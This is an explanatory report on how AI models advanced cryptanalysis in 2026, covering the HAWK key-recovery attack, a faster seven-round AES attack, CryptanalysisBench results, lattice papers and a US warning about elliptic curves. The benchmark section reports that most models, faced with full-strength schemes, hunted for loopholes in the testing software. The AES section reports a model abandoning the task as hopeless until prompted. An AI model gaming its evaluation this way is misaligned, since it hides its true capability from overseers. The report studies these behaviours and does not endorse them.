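# How AI codebreaking and AI-aided protection shift control over secrets among states, companies and AI operators

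## How does encryption protect information, and what counts as breaking it?

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key, a string of bits, can read it. The method of scrambling is usually public, and only the key is secret. Browsers, messaging apps, banks and armies depend on encryption. A related tool, the digital signature, lets a reader check who produced a message and whether anyone has altered it since. Cryptanalysis is the study of how to defeat encryption or signatures without the key.

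Until recently, cryptanalysis was the work of human mathematicians, many of them in intelligence agencies. AI systems now do some of it too. On 2 December 2026, US officials warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The harm such a discovery can do depends on which part of an encrypted connection it affects and how much work it saves an attacker.

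### The parts of an encrypted connection

Browsers normally open secure web pages using a protocol called Transport Layer Security (TLS). Its current version, specified in Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, has two parts. In the handshake, the browser and server agree on keys and the server proves its identity. The record protocol then uses those keys to encrypt the content.

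The browser begins the handshake by sending a random number, a list of the ciphers it supports and a "key share", which is the public half of a key pair it has just made. The server replies with a key share of its own. Each side combines its own private half with the other's public half, and both arrive at the same secret without sending it. Public-key cryptography thus lets two parties with no prior contact agree on a secret even if an eavesdropper records every message between them.

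At this point the browser shares a secret with another computer but has not verified whose computer it is. An interceptor could have agreed one secret with the browser and another with the real server, then read everything while passing messages between them. So the server sends a certificate, a document in which a certificate authority (an organisation that browser makers trust) vouches that a given public key belongs to a named site. The server also sends a signature over the whole handshake, made with the matching private key. An interceptor without that key cannot produce the signature.

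The two sides then encrypt the content with symmetric encryption, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. The usual cipher is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which four of the five options in Rescorla's specification use. Symmetric ciphers are fast, but they require a shared key, so strangers must first use the slower public-key step to establish one. Even when everything works, TLS does not hide the length of what it carries, and an observer can sometimes work out from lengths and timing which film from a fixed catalogue a viewer is watching.

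The key agreement produces the AES key, so an eavesdropper who can break the key agreement can compute the AES key and read the content, even if AES itself has no flaws.

### The mathematics underneath

Public-key methods need a calculation that is easy in one direction and very hard in reverse. RSA, published in 1978 and named after its three inventors, uses multiplication. Anyone can multiply 59 by 71 to get 4,189, but recovering the two factors takes some trial and error, and no known method can factor a 925-digit product on a conventional computer in a practical amount of time. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin notes in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that mathematicians have studied factoring for about 350 years.

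Elliptic-curve cryptography (ECC) relies on a different problem, the discrete logarithm. A toy version uses remainders after division by 17. Alice and Bob publicly agree on the number 3. Alice secretly picks 6, computes 3^6, and sends the remainder, 15. Bob secretly picks 7 and sends the remainder of 3^7, which is 11. Alice then raises 11 to the power of 6, Bob raises 15 to the power of 7, and both get a remainder of 8. An eavesdropper has seen 3, 17, 15 and 11, and to find the 8 she must work out which power of 3 leaves 15. With numbers this small, she can try all sixteen possibilities. Elliptic curves replace the remainders with points on a curve and a rule for adding them. On the common curves P-256 and Curve25519, the secret is a number of about 256 bits.

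ECC provides the same security as RSA with shorter keys, and in 2005 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged users to switch to it. By 2015 the agency had begun to worry about quantum computers, and it advised those who had not yet switched to save their money for newer methods, known as post-quantum cryptography (PQC). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first PQC standards in 2024.

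ML-KEM, the main standard for key agreement, works a little differently from the exchange above. Alice makes a key pair and publishes one half. Bob uses that half to produce a secret and a ciphertext, then sends her the ciphertext. Alice uses her private half to recover the same secret from it. According to NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (2024), ML-KEM's security is related to the difficulty of solving "noisy linear equations", a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A method taught in school can solve a hundred exact equations in a hundred unknowns. If each equation contains a small random error, the same method compounds the errors until the answer is lost. ML-DSA, the main post-quantum standard for signatures, also rests on lattice problems.

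AES mixes and substitutes bits over ten or more rounds, rather than relying on a single problem of this kind. Cryptographers trust it because decades of attempts to find a pattern have had little success.

A faster way to factor therefore does not appear to offer a way to solve noisy equations or break AES. The US AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) relied on this separation in a joint statement of 5 December, writing that the weaknesses they had found do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards because those rest on different mathematical principles. Bellovin drew a similar inference from the government's advice: trouble with some elliptic curves, while RSA remains acceptable, suggests that the AI systems have made no progress on factoring.

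The evidence for this separation comes from experience, since nobody has published a proof that any of these problems is hard. Factoring and discrete logarithms turned out to be more alike than they look, because a large enough quantum computer would solve both. NIST's *What Is Post-Quantum Cryptography?* explains that the agency wants more than one algorithm for each kind of application in case one fails. Three of the first four algorithms it chose for post-quantum standards use lattices, and the fourth uses hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short fingerprint.

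### Security levels

Cryptographers measure the strength of a method by the number of operations needed to break it, written as a power of two. A security level of 128 bits means that breaking the method takes about 2^128 operations. For a good symmetric cipher with a 128-bit key, that is the work of trying every key.

The largest supercomputers perform roughly 10^18 operations a second. If testing a key took only one operation, which is a generous assumption, such a machine would need 3.4 × 10^20 seconds to try all 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible 128-bit keys. That is about 10^13 years, or hundreds of times the age of the universe. Each bit removed from the key halves the work, so the same machine could try all 2^80 (about 1.2 × 10^24) possible 80-bit keys in 1.2 million seconds, or 14 days.

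The key sizes in the table come from NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft of the agency's general guidance. The times are based on the same imaginary machine.

| Security level | Time at 10^18 operations a second | Symmetric cipher | RSA key | Elliptic-curve key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | 14 days | Two-key Triple DES | 1,024 bits | 160 bits |
| 112 bits | 165 million years | Three-key Triple DES | 2,048 bits | 224 bits |
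| 128 bits | 10^13 years | AES-128 | 3,072 bits | 256 bits |
| 192 bits | 10^32 years | AES-192 | 7,680 bits | 384 bits |
| 256 bits | 10^51 years | AES-256 | 15,360 bits | 512 bits |

RSA keys have to be so long because factoring algorithms are much faster than trying one divisor after another. An elliptic-curve key needs twice as many bits as its security level because the best published general attack takes about as many steps as the square root of the number of possible secrets. For a 256-bit key, that is the square root of 2^256, or 2^128. The security level in the first column therefore depends on the best published attack as well as the key's length, and a better algorithm can suddenly lower the level of keys already in use.

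*Too Much Crypto* (Aumasson, 2019) recounts how cryptographers once rated BN256, an elliptic curve from a specialised family, at 128 bits of security and later revised the estimate to about 100. The 28-bit drop cut the estimated work of breaking it by a factor of about 270 million. The internet company Cloudflare and the cryptocurrency Zcash moved to a stronger curve, though both acknowledged that the risk was not practical. The imaginary machine would still need 40,000 years to perform 2^100 operations.

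NIST's 2025 draft says that advances in cryptanalysis and the prospect of quantum computers have called into question the practice of rating security with a single number. It instead ranks post-quantum methods by comparison. Breaking the smallest version of ML-KEM should take at least as much computation as a key search on AES-128, and breaking the largest should take at least as much as a key search on AES-256.

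### Theoretical and practical breaks

Among cryptographers, a break is any attack that takes less work than the designers promised. By that standard AES-128 is already broken, because a known attack on the full cipher takes about 2^126 operations, a quarter of the promised work. The attack would take nearly three trillion years on the machine above. The break is therefore theoretical rather than practical, meaning that nobody has the resources to carry it out, and nobody has stopped using AES because of it.

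Aumasson, a cryptographer who thinks his colleagues worry too much about theoretical attacks, proposes four grades for an encryption method under attack. It is "analyzed" if researchers have learned something about its structure but their attack is no better than trying every key. It is "attacked" if the attack is faster than trying every key but still far from practical, such as one that takes 2^220 operations on a 256-bit cipher. It is "wounded" if the attack takes around 2^100 operations, because a further improvement could make the attack practical, and changing the algorithm may be sensible. It is "broken" only if the attack is practical, at around 2^80 operations.

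Counting only operations can also make an attack look more practical than it is. Researchers broke MISTY1, an older cipher, with about 2^70 operations, which the imaginary machine would complete in twenty minutes. But the attack needs the encrypted form of every possible 64-bit block under the victim's key, and no victim would supply those nearly 150 billion gigabytes of data. Memory requirements can also make an attack less practical than trying every key. Anyone able to build the 2^99 units of memory needed for a 2^100-step attack could spend far less on extra processors and search through 2^128 keys just as quickly.

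Aumasson doubts the saying, popularized by the security writer Bruce Schneier, that attacks always get better and never get worse. Attacks on AES improved only slightly between 1998 and 2019, and he expects those on modern symmetric ciphers to level off. His evidence is good for symmetric ciphers but carries less weight for public-key methods, whose security depends on one structured problem that a new idea might make easier to solve, as happened with BN256. The evidence also comes from a time when only people were searching for attacks.

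### Reading the past and forging the present

A practical break of key agreement does a different kind of damage from a practical break of signatures. It lets an attacker decrypt any recording of an encrypted connection, however old. Later repairs can't protect recordings the attacker already has.

A forged signature can deceive only someone who checks it after it is made. An attacker can use one to pose as a bank's website or pass off malicious software as a genuine update, but not to break into a conversation that ended last year. The damage stops once every device refuses the weak signatures. This takes longer than it sounds, because a forger needs only one vulnerable anchor, a key that devices trust without further proof. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) points out that authentication becomes secure only when no vulnerable anchor remains.

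Signed documents that people consult long afterwards, such as contracts, are an exception. In NIST's example, if a thief obtains a signing key on day 15, a message that the recipient has held since day 1 is still good, because the recipient can show that it predates the theft. If nobody can show that a document predates the theft, it becomes suspect, because the thief could have signed and backdated it.

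In a "harvest now, decrypt later" attack, an adversary stores encrypted traffic today in the hope of reading it when a method becomes available. The phrase became common in discussions of quantum computers, but it applies to any future attack. According to *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026), the NSA said on 2 December 2026 that adversaries were already collecting data this way. The usefulness of the stored traffic depends on how long its secrets stay valuable. Bellovin says the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, whereas he does not much mind who reads his Amazon purchases by then.

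Forward secrecy limits what an attacker can do with recorded traffic. Older versions of TLS allowed a browser to send the session's secret encrypted with the server's long-term RSA key, so a thief who stole the matching private key could decrypt years of recorded traffic. TLS 1.3 dropped this method. Its public-key exchanges use a fresh key for each session, so one stolen or recovered key does not open past traffic, provided that both sides erase the session's secrets afterwards. However, a thief with the server's signing key can still impersonate the server in later handshakes.

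Forward secrecy gives less protection against a mathematical break, because a recorded handshake includes both public key shares, and an attacker who can compute discrete logarithms can work out the session's secret from either one. It does force the attacker to repeat the work for each session. If breaking one key took 2^80 operations, the imaginary machine would open about 26 sessions a year, unless work on one key could be reused on the next. A server's signing key would be a better target, since it often stays in use for months and the attacker would only have to break it once in that time.

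When encryption protects only the link between a device and a server, the server's owner can read whatever arrives. With end-to-end encryption, only the communicating devices hold the keys, so the service provider passes on messages it cannot read. A thief or a court that obtains the provider's stored messages gets ciphertext. But apps that offer end-to-end encryption have relied largely on the same elliptic curves as the web, so a practical break of those curves would expose recorded messages protected by either method.

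### States, companies and AI operators

States are one of the three groups with the most at stake when codebreaking becomes easier or harder. They gather signals intelligence, which is intelligence from intercepted communications and other electronic signals, and they also have their own secrets to protect. The NSA does both jobs, so a new attack gives it a way to gather intelligence but also makes the systems it defends vulnerable.

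Companies mostly defend secrets, including their own trade secrets and their customers' records. Many also carry other people's messages, so police and spies ask them for information. Few companies design their own cryptography; they buy it inside products and depend on someone else to replace it.

AI operators, the firms that develop or run AI models for others, have the same kinds of data to protect as other companies. But some can now also find attacks on encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, reported them to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. When a customer types a confidential question into a chatbot, TLS protects it only as far as the operator's server, where it must be readable for the model to process it.

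## Which encryption methods have AI systems weakened in published research?

As of early December 2026, no published work by an AI system provides a practical way to break a widely used encryption method. However, AI systems have eliminated a candidate for a US signature standard, sped up an attack on a shortened form of AES, and found a quantum attack on the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA that is too resource-intensive for anyone to run. The elliptic-curve weakness behind the US warning of 2 December is still unpublished, so outside cryptographers cannot check it as they have checked these results.

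### Machine learning before 2026

Researchers first used machine learning on small targets. In 2019 Gohr trained a neural network to help attack Speck32/64, a small block cipher. Given pairs of encrypted messages, the network learned to tell whether the original messages differed in a chosen way, which a good cipher should conceal. Gohr used it to recover keys more efficiently. In 2022 Wenger and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network inside language models, to recover secrets from the noisy linear equations on which lattice cryptography relies. Their attack worked only when the equations had few unknowns.

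General-purpose language models were still poor at breaking codes in 2025. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Mismatched-Generalization*, Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025) tested nine models on texts encrypted or encoded in nine ways. The best, Claude 3.5, recovered 98% of the texts in a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter three places along the alphabet, but only 1% of those in the Vigenère cipher, which codebreakers had mastered by the 19th century. No model decrypted any AES or RSA text. The AES failure is weak evidence of poor codebreaking, since no human could have done it either. The RSA failure is stronger evidence, because the researchers used the number 3,233, which anyone can factor by hand into 53 and 61.

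A year later, another Claude model improved on specialists' published attacks. Part of the gain came from different conditions. The models in the 2025 test could use at most 1,536 tokens (word fragments) to answer, whereas the 2026 attack on shortened AES used a billion, along with tools for running experiments.

### The hidden symmetry in HAWK

On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented two attacks that the company's researchers had developed with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. The more damaging attack was against HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that had survived two rounds of expert review in a NIST competition for additional post-quantum signatures. NIST moved nine schemes into the competition's third round in May 2026, and HAWK alone among them used lattices, according to The Hacker News (2026).

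A HAWK public key gives the lengths of a set of vectors and the angles between them, but not their coordinates. In a two-dimensional toy version, the secret might be the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results gives 5 for the first vector with itself, 2 for the second with itself, and 3 for the two together. The owner publishes these three values, and anyone who finds whole-number vectors that produce them can sign in the owner's name. Finding such vectors takes seconds in two dimensions, but HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions proposed for use, has 1,024 dimensions.

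The attack uses an automorphism, a symmetry that maps a lattice exactly onto itself without changing any distance, as a quarter-turn does to a square grid. HAWK's lattice has some obvious automorphisms that do not help an attacker. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, proved that knowing a less obvious one would let an attacker work in a lattice with at most half as many dimensions, halving the number of security bits. But nobody knew how to find one from a public key, so HAWK remained safe.

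Mythos Preview found a way. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, set out the method, which takes three steps:

1. HAWK's vectors are made of polynomials in a symbol ζ. Replacing ζ with −ζ flips the sign of every odd power. Doing this to the secret key B gives a second matrix, τ(B), and the product V = B⁻¹τ(B) captures the difference between them. The attacker cannot compute V directly without knowing B. However, V also satisfies a set of linear equations whose coefficients come from the public key. The whole-number solutions to those equations form a new lattice with n dimensions, where the original had 2n, and V is one of its shortest vectors.
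2. The attacker searches the new lattice for its shortest vectors with an algorithm that the cryptographer Léo Ducas had published. The algorithm never has to solve a shortest-vector problem in more than n/2 + 1 dimensions. For HAWK-512 that means 257 dimensions, compared with 452 for the best earlier attack.
3. V supplies the missing automorphism, and the method of van Gent and Pulles turns it into a working signing key.

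Earlier attacks in this family all used a different symmetry, which replaces ζ with 1/ζ. Here, that symmetry gives a lattice with 3n/2 dimensions and saves the attacker much less.

Anthropic reported that the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2^64 to 2^38. Straznickas and Weis give the starting figure as 2^62 and explain that both numbers cover one run of the most computationally demanding step. Either way, the work falls by a factor of tens of millions. They recovered the secret keys for two HAWK-256 public keys, each within a few hours on a single 96-core server, and HAWK's own software accepted signatures made with the recovered keys.

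However, HAWK-256's designers published it as a challenge for cryptanalysts, not for use. The attack is still far from practical against the versions they proposed for use. It reduces the number of logic-gate operations needed from 2^150 to 2^108 for HAWK-512, and from 2^288 to 2^182 for HAWK-1024. Anthropic's summary that the attack cuts key strength "in half" fits the number of dimensions better than these proven totals. A less cautious estimate by Straznickas and Weis, which assumes that lattice algorithms perform as they usually do, is closer to half, at about 2^81 for HAWK-512. None of these figures includes the work of reading memory.

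Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for model access. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, with access to published papers and mathematical software. One copy dismissed the key idea as infeasible, another found how to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. However, van Gent and Pulles had already shown exactly what an attacker needed to find, which gave the model a strong starting point.

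Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June. They withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the attack became public, according to the newsletter Qtonic Quantum. Doubling the key size would have restored the lost security, but HAWK's main attraction was its small size and speed. The attack does not work on Falcon, a related scheme that NIST is standardising, or on ML-DSA.

Human cryptographers were also making progress toward breaking HAWK. *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that would require computation growing only polynomially with the key size, a far more serious break than Anthropic's. The attack depends on four unproved assumptions about numbers, whereas Straznickas and Weis proved their reduction without any.

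### Seven rounds of AES

AES-128 scrambles each block of data in ten rounds. Nobody has made much progress against all ten, so cryptanalysts study versions with fewer rounds to see how many an attack can break. Mythos Preview made an existing attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster, depending on how one measures the running time.

In this meet-in-the-middle attack, the attacker computes a large table of intermediate values in advance, then works from the observed messages towards the middle of the cipher and looks for a match in the table. In the earlier attack, the attacker had to try 256 possible values at one stage and look up each one. Mythos Preview devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256 values, so a single lookup is enough. It named this fingerprint the Möbius Bridge. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, so the model found other ways to save time.

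Even the faster attack takes about 2^89 operations, or about twenty years on the imaginary machine that performs 10^18 operations a second. The data requirement is a much bigger obstacle, because the attacker must get the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen blocks under the same key, about four trillion times as much data as the impractical attack on MISTY1 requires.

The three missing rounds also matter more than a factor of 800. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) lists the best published attacks on AES as taking about 2^16 operations for five rounds, 2^40 for six and 2^100 for seven. The seventh round therefore multiplies the work by about 2^60, while the new method reduces it by a factor of less than 2^10. The best known attack on the full cipher still takes about 2^126 operations.

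Humans guided the AES work mostly by encouraging the model. The model ended early runs by reporting that AES was too well studied to yield anything. A researcher replied that models tend to give up on problems they think are impossible, and the model rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas. Over the next three days, it received three substantive prompts, one of which told it that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". It then found the Möbius Bridge and refined the attack over a few more days. This project also cost about $100,000.

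Checking the result took longer than finding it. Nobody can run an attack that needs 2^105 encrypted blocks, so people had to check the argument on paper. Two Anthropic researchers, neither a cryptographer, needed nearly a month to become confident the method was correct. The company also consulted academics and published the reasoning the model wrote in the session where it found the main idea.

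Anthropic reported preliminary results on other shortened ciphers, which are easier to test because anyone can pick a random key and see whether the attack recovers it. LEA, a cipher for small devices, has 24 rounds. The best published attack on 13 of them needs 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 operations. Mythos Preview produced one that needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. It also found a practical attack on six of the 32 rounds of the cipher Serpent. These gains are much larger than the one on AES, probably because far fewer people had studied those ciphers, but both ciphers have many more rounds than the attacks cover.

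### Why the HAWK result matters more

The day after Anthropic's announcement, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, assessed both attacks on his blog, Cryptography Engineering. He considered the HAWK attack "very meaningful" because the scheme had a real chance of becoming a standard and was now very unlikely to. He found the AES attack much less interesting, describing it as a modest improvement on work from 2013. He also questioned whether the AES speed-up would survive if someone worked out every detail, since nobody can run that attack to check it, whereas the HAWK code can be run.

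The HAWK attack worried Green because the model combined known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before, without inventing fundamentally new mathematics. The same work can be repeated on other schemes with more computing time.

Green expects symmetric ciphers such as AES to hold up well, because their designers deliberately make them messy and hard to untangle. Public-key methods need a problem with a neat structure, so that the owner of the private key can reverse the encryption. Cryptographers have found only a handful of such problems, and Green thinks too few people have studied even the old ones to rule out good attacks that are still undiscovered. He named lattices and error-correcting codes as the least explored. The most important new results of the next four months concerned public-key cryptography, which fits his distinction.

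Green also expects the need to check results to limit progress, because models are better at producing results that look real than at producing real ones. An unchecked claim could do a lot of damage, whoever makes it. According to the security company Keyfactor, Simon posted a lattice paper that same week, on 31 July, with a result that, if correct, would have undermined the security of ML-KEM and ML-DSA against quantum computers. Three other researchers refuted it on 15 August.

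### A test on 191 schemes

Anthropic chose HAWK and AES as targets, then reported the attacks because they worked. CryptanalysisBench, which the company built with academic cryptographers and released at the same time, gives a better idea of how often models fail. Each of its 191 tasks is based on a real cipher, hash function, signature scheme or similar method, and most come from losing entries in NIST competitions.

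In each task, the model receives the scheme's source code and plays a game against a separate program that holds the secret key. It might have to recover the key, forge a message or tell which of two messages the program encrypted. The model then submits an attack script, which the benchmark runs against fresh keys. In games where random guessing would win half the time, the script must win at least 17 of 20 rounds, which would happen by luck about once in a thousand attempts. Running the script avoids the problem that slowed the checking of the AES result, but it excludes attacks that need too much computation to run.

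The benchmark has three parts. Tier 1 contains 49 schemes that people had already broken in practice. Tier 2 contains 142 schemes, and Fluri and colleagues had found published practical attacks on only four of them. Models try to break each Tier 2 scheme at full strength and in three scaled-down versions. A separate challenge set contains shortened versions of well-known ciphers, including seven-round AES, for which the best attacks still need too much computation to carry out.

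The researchers tested five models and counted a scheme as broken if a model succeeded in at least one of two attempts. The table shows the percentage of schemes that each model broke.

| Schemes | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 85.7 | 75.5 | 75.5 | 73.5 | 65.3 |
| Tier 2, easy | 35.7 | 19.3 | 17.1 | 22.1 | 14.3 |
| Tier 2, medium | 23.6 | 11.4 | 8.6 | 13.6 | 9.3 |
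| Tier 2, hard | 16.9 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| Tier 2, full strength | 8.9 | 7.4 | 6.7 | 5.9 | 4.4 |

GLM-5.2, the weakest of the five models, still broke 32 of the 49 schemes in Tier 1. Its weights are openly available to download, so anyone with enough hardware can run it.

Those Tier 1 scores may partly reflect memory, because papers describing the attacks could have been in the models' training data. To test this, the researchers included AIMer, a Korean signature scheme. Human cryptographers published a paper attacking its core function in May 2026, after the reported training cutoffs of all the models. Several models recovered the secret when they could collect enough data about it, so they could find attacks they had not read about. Mythos 5 used a trick that needed less data than the simpler of the paper's two methods. No model rediscovered the paper's more powerful main method.

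No model broke SIKE, a post-quantum candidate that human researchers had broken with an hour of computation on a laptop. The models usually identified the right weakness in a scheme but ran out of time while turning it into a working program. Scores may therefore rise if models are given more time, even without better mathematical ideas.

#### New flaws in SpoC and KINDI

The five models together broke 14 Tier 2 schemes at full strength, but ten of those breaks exploited programming errors in the sample code and two exploited gaps in the written specification. Only the breaks of SpoC and KINDI exploited flaws in the design itself, which Fluri and colleagues believe were previously unknown.

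SpoC encrypts messages and detects tampering. Normally it scrambles its internal state, which contains the key, before it produces any output. In the 128-bit version, the designers left out the first scramble when the message and its accompanying data are both empty. An attacker who requests the encryption of an empty message and then a one-block message learns the whole internal state after a single scramble. The scramble is reversible, so the attacker can undo it to recover the key. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 each found this attack, using the same two requests.

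KINDI is a lattice-based method for agreeing on keys. Such schemes usually defend against altered ciphertexts by encrypting the recovered message again and checking that the result matches the ciphertext received. KINDI's designers had published a proof that only one ciphertext could produce any given key, so they omitted this check to save time. Mythos 5 found that the proof was wrong. Slightly altered ciphertexts can produce the same key, so an attacker can work out the private key by sending many of them and watching how the recipient reacts.

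Neither discovery endangers anyone's data, because NIST did not choose either scheme. But SpoC's flaw takes only a paragraph to explain, and everyone who reviewed the scheme in a public competition missed it. Little-used ciphers that never went through such a competition may well have similar flaws. Schneier (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, called the results early but "definitely something to watch".

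#### What scaled-down breaks predict

Cryptanalysts often practise on weakened schemes, and a model that breaks more of them is probably a better cryptanalyst. Mythos 5 broke 61 Tier 2 schemes in at least one version, compared with 24 for GLM-5.2. Its lead was largest on the hard versions, where it broke about eight schemes by real cryptanalysis and the other models broke roughly one each.

It is much harder to predict from such a success whether the full scheme will be broken. Security can drop suddenly when a designer removes a round or shortens a key, as the figures for AES show, and an attack that works below that point may have no equivalent above it. Most of the successful attacks used textbook methods that worked only because the scheme had been weakened. Scaling down can also introduce new faults. One script shortened a hash function so that the function ignored the last part of every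 message. Eight or nine of each model's successful attacks relied on accidental faults like this.

HAWK-256 was also a small version, but breaking it revealed much more about the larger ones because Straznickas and Weis proved that their method works for every size of HAWK and calculated how the required computation grows. Running it on the smallest size confirmed an attack that already applied to the rest. No such proof connects seven-round AES with ten-round AES.

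Most models given a full-strength scheme concluded that it was secure and spent their remaining time looking for loopholes in the testing software. The exception was Opus 4.8, which tended to test a real attack and then report that it could not break the scheme.

### The November lattice papers

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, containing results that an internal research version of Claude had found, along with computer-checked proofs in the language Lean. One paper describes a quantum attack on the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the other three support the security of lattice methods.

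ML-KEM was already in wide use by then. According to Martin, about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare's network used it, usually combined with an older method that protects against conventional computers.

The quantum attack exploits a shortcut that makes these standards efficient. A lattice problem with no special structure needs a large table of numbers. ML-KEM builds its table from square blocks of 256 rows and stores only one row of each block, because shifting that row along and changing some signs produces the others. This makes keys much smaller but gives the table a pattern, which Anthropic's algorithm uses. The best practical attacks treat the lattice as if it had no structure, according to Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*.

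Cryptographers had believed that the time needed for a quantum attack would grow exponentially with the block size n. The new algorithm takes "quasi-polynomial" time, which grows roughly like n raised to the power of log n. Ignoring other factors, increasing the block size from 256 to 1,024 raises an exponential running time from 2^256 to 2^1024 steps, and a quasi-polynomial one from 2^64 to 2^100.

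The omitted factors protect the standards. The exponent is also multiplied by an expression that grows with k, the number of blocks along each side of the table. A factor of just 16 would turn 2^64 into 2^1024. ML-KEM and ML-DSA also keep n at 256 in every version and increase k to reach higher security levels, whereas the attack's advantage appears as n grows.

Anthropic had shared the findings on 16 November with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a newly formed panel of cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the amount of computation the attack needs as "galactic". Even under assumptions that favour the attacker, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Previously known attacks need vastly less computation but are also far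 out of reach.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was more alarmed at first. Before the paper came out, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that nobody could still consider the structured lattice problems hard for quantum computers, and that some of the main "post-quantum" methods were therefore not post-quantum. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, records that after reading the paper Aaronson added that the computation required is also exponential in a polynomial of k, and that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether someone can improve that part. He and CIRG both see no danger to existing systems for now. Aaronson was describing what happens as n increases without limit, while CIRG was describing the sizes people use.

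CIRG expects improvements to the attack in the near future, but does not know whether any will make the standards themselves easier to break. Anthropic said that its result had lowered its "long-term confidence" in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, although it could not turn the method into a practical threat. Ryan, of the security firm Trail of Bits, advised organisations already using the standards to do nothing yet, because rushing to change keys or algorithms could lead to a mistake that exposes data.

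The three supporting papers strengthen the theory behind systems that use lattices without the repeating pattern, which makes those systems look safer. Anthropic reported that it had found no better quantum attack on them. It also found no better attack with conventional computers on any mainstream lattice method, with or without the pattern. CIRG treats these failed attacks as meaningful evidence of security, though they show only what one company's model could not do. It has asked AI developers to publish what they tried and how much effort they spent, because a failed attack is hard to interpret without that information.

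An advance by OpenAI has since led to a theoretical attack on structured lattices that needs no quantum computer. On 26 October the company announced that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that certain logic puzzles always take exponential time to solve. On 21 November the cryptographer Nigel Smart circulated a note, written by ChatGPT under his direction, that applies the method to some structured lattice problems with simplified secrets. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, found no realistic size at which this would beat existing attacks. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the underlying algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store.

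## What is known about the undisclosed weakness behind the US warning of December 2026?

As of 8 December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the governments they informed have not said which encryption methods the undisclosed findings weaken, or by how much. The two companies have confirmed that the weaknesses are mathematical and affect cryptography in use, but not the post-quantum standards. Unnamed sources told the New York Times that the problem concerns elliptic curves. Outsiders have inferred that 256-bit curves such as P-256 and Curve25519 offer less than the expected 128 bits of security. For P-256, this inference is more likely right than wrong, although some of the best-known evidence for it is weak.

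### From the discovery to the warnings

The dates of the discovery come from the Times report of 7 December. Anthropic had known of the weakness since at least October, according to Tangermann's (2026) account of that report in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*. OpenAI "largely replicated" it in November, according to Stone (2026) in *AI Elliptic Curve Weakness*. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote only that their researchers "separately found weaknesses", and they are withholding the exact dates.

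It matters whether OpenAI's researchers replicated Anthropic's result or found the weakness separately. If they knew nothing of Anthropic's result, a third developer could probably find the weakness too. If they knew where to look, the discovery may be harder to repeat, although everyone now knows that there is a weakness to find.

Google may have known about the weakness before the public did. *Google quietly added a quantum-proof lock to Chrome* (Cubbins, 2026) reports that 11 days before the US warning, Google hurriedly changed the key that Chrome uses to verify its remote settings. But Google was already moving to post-quantum cryptography, so the timing is only weak evidence that it knew.

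By late November, there were rumours that AI models were close to solving P versus NP, a mathematical problem with large implications for encryption. Anthropic then published its lattice papers on 30 November, two days before the warning, and many readers confused the two. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the warning to those papers. The two companies later said the undisclosed weaknesses were unrelated to the papers.

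The US government made two announcements on 2 December. In a press release, the NSA (2026) told the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, which include classified and military networks, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said "frontier SI companies" had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for advanced AI. The agency published a technical advisory alongside the release.

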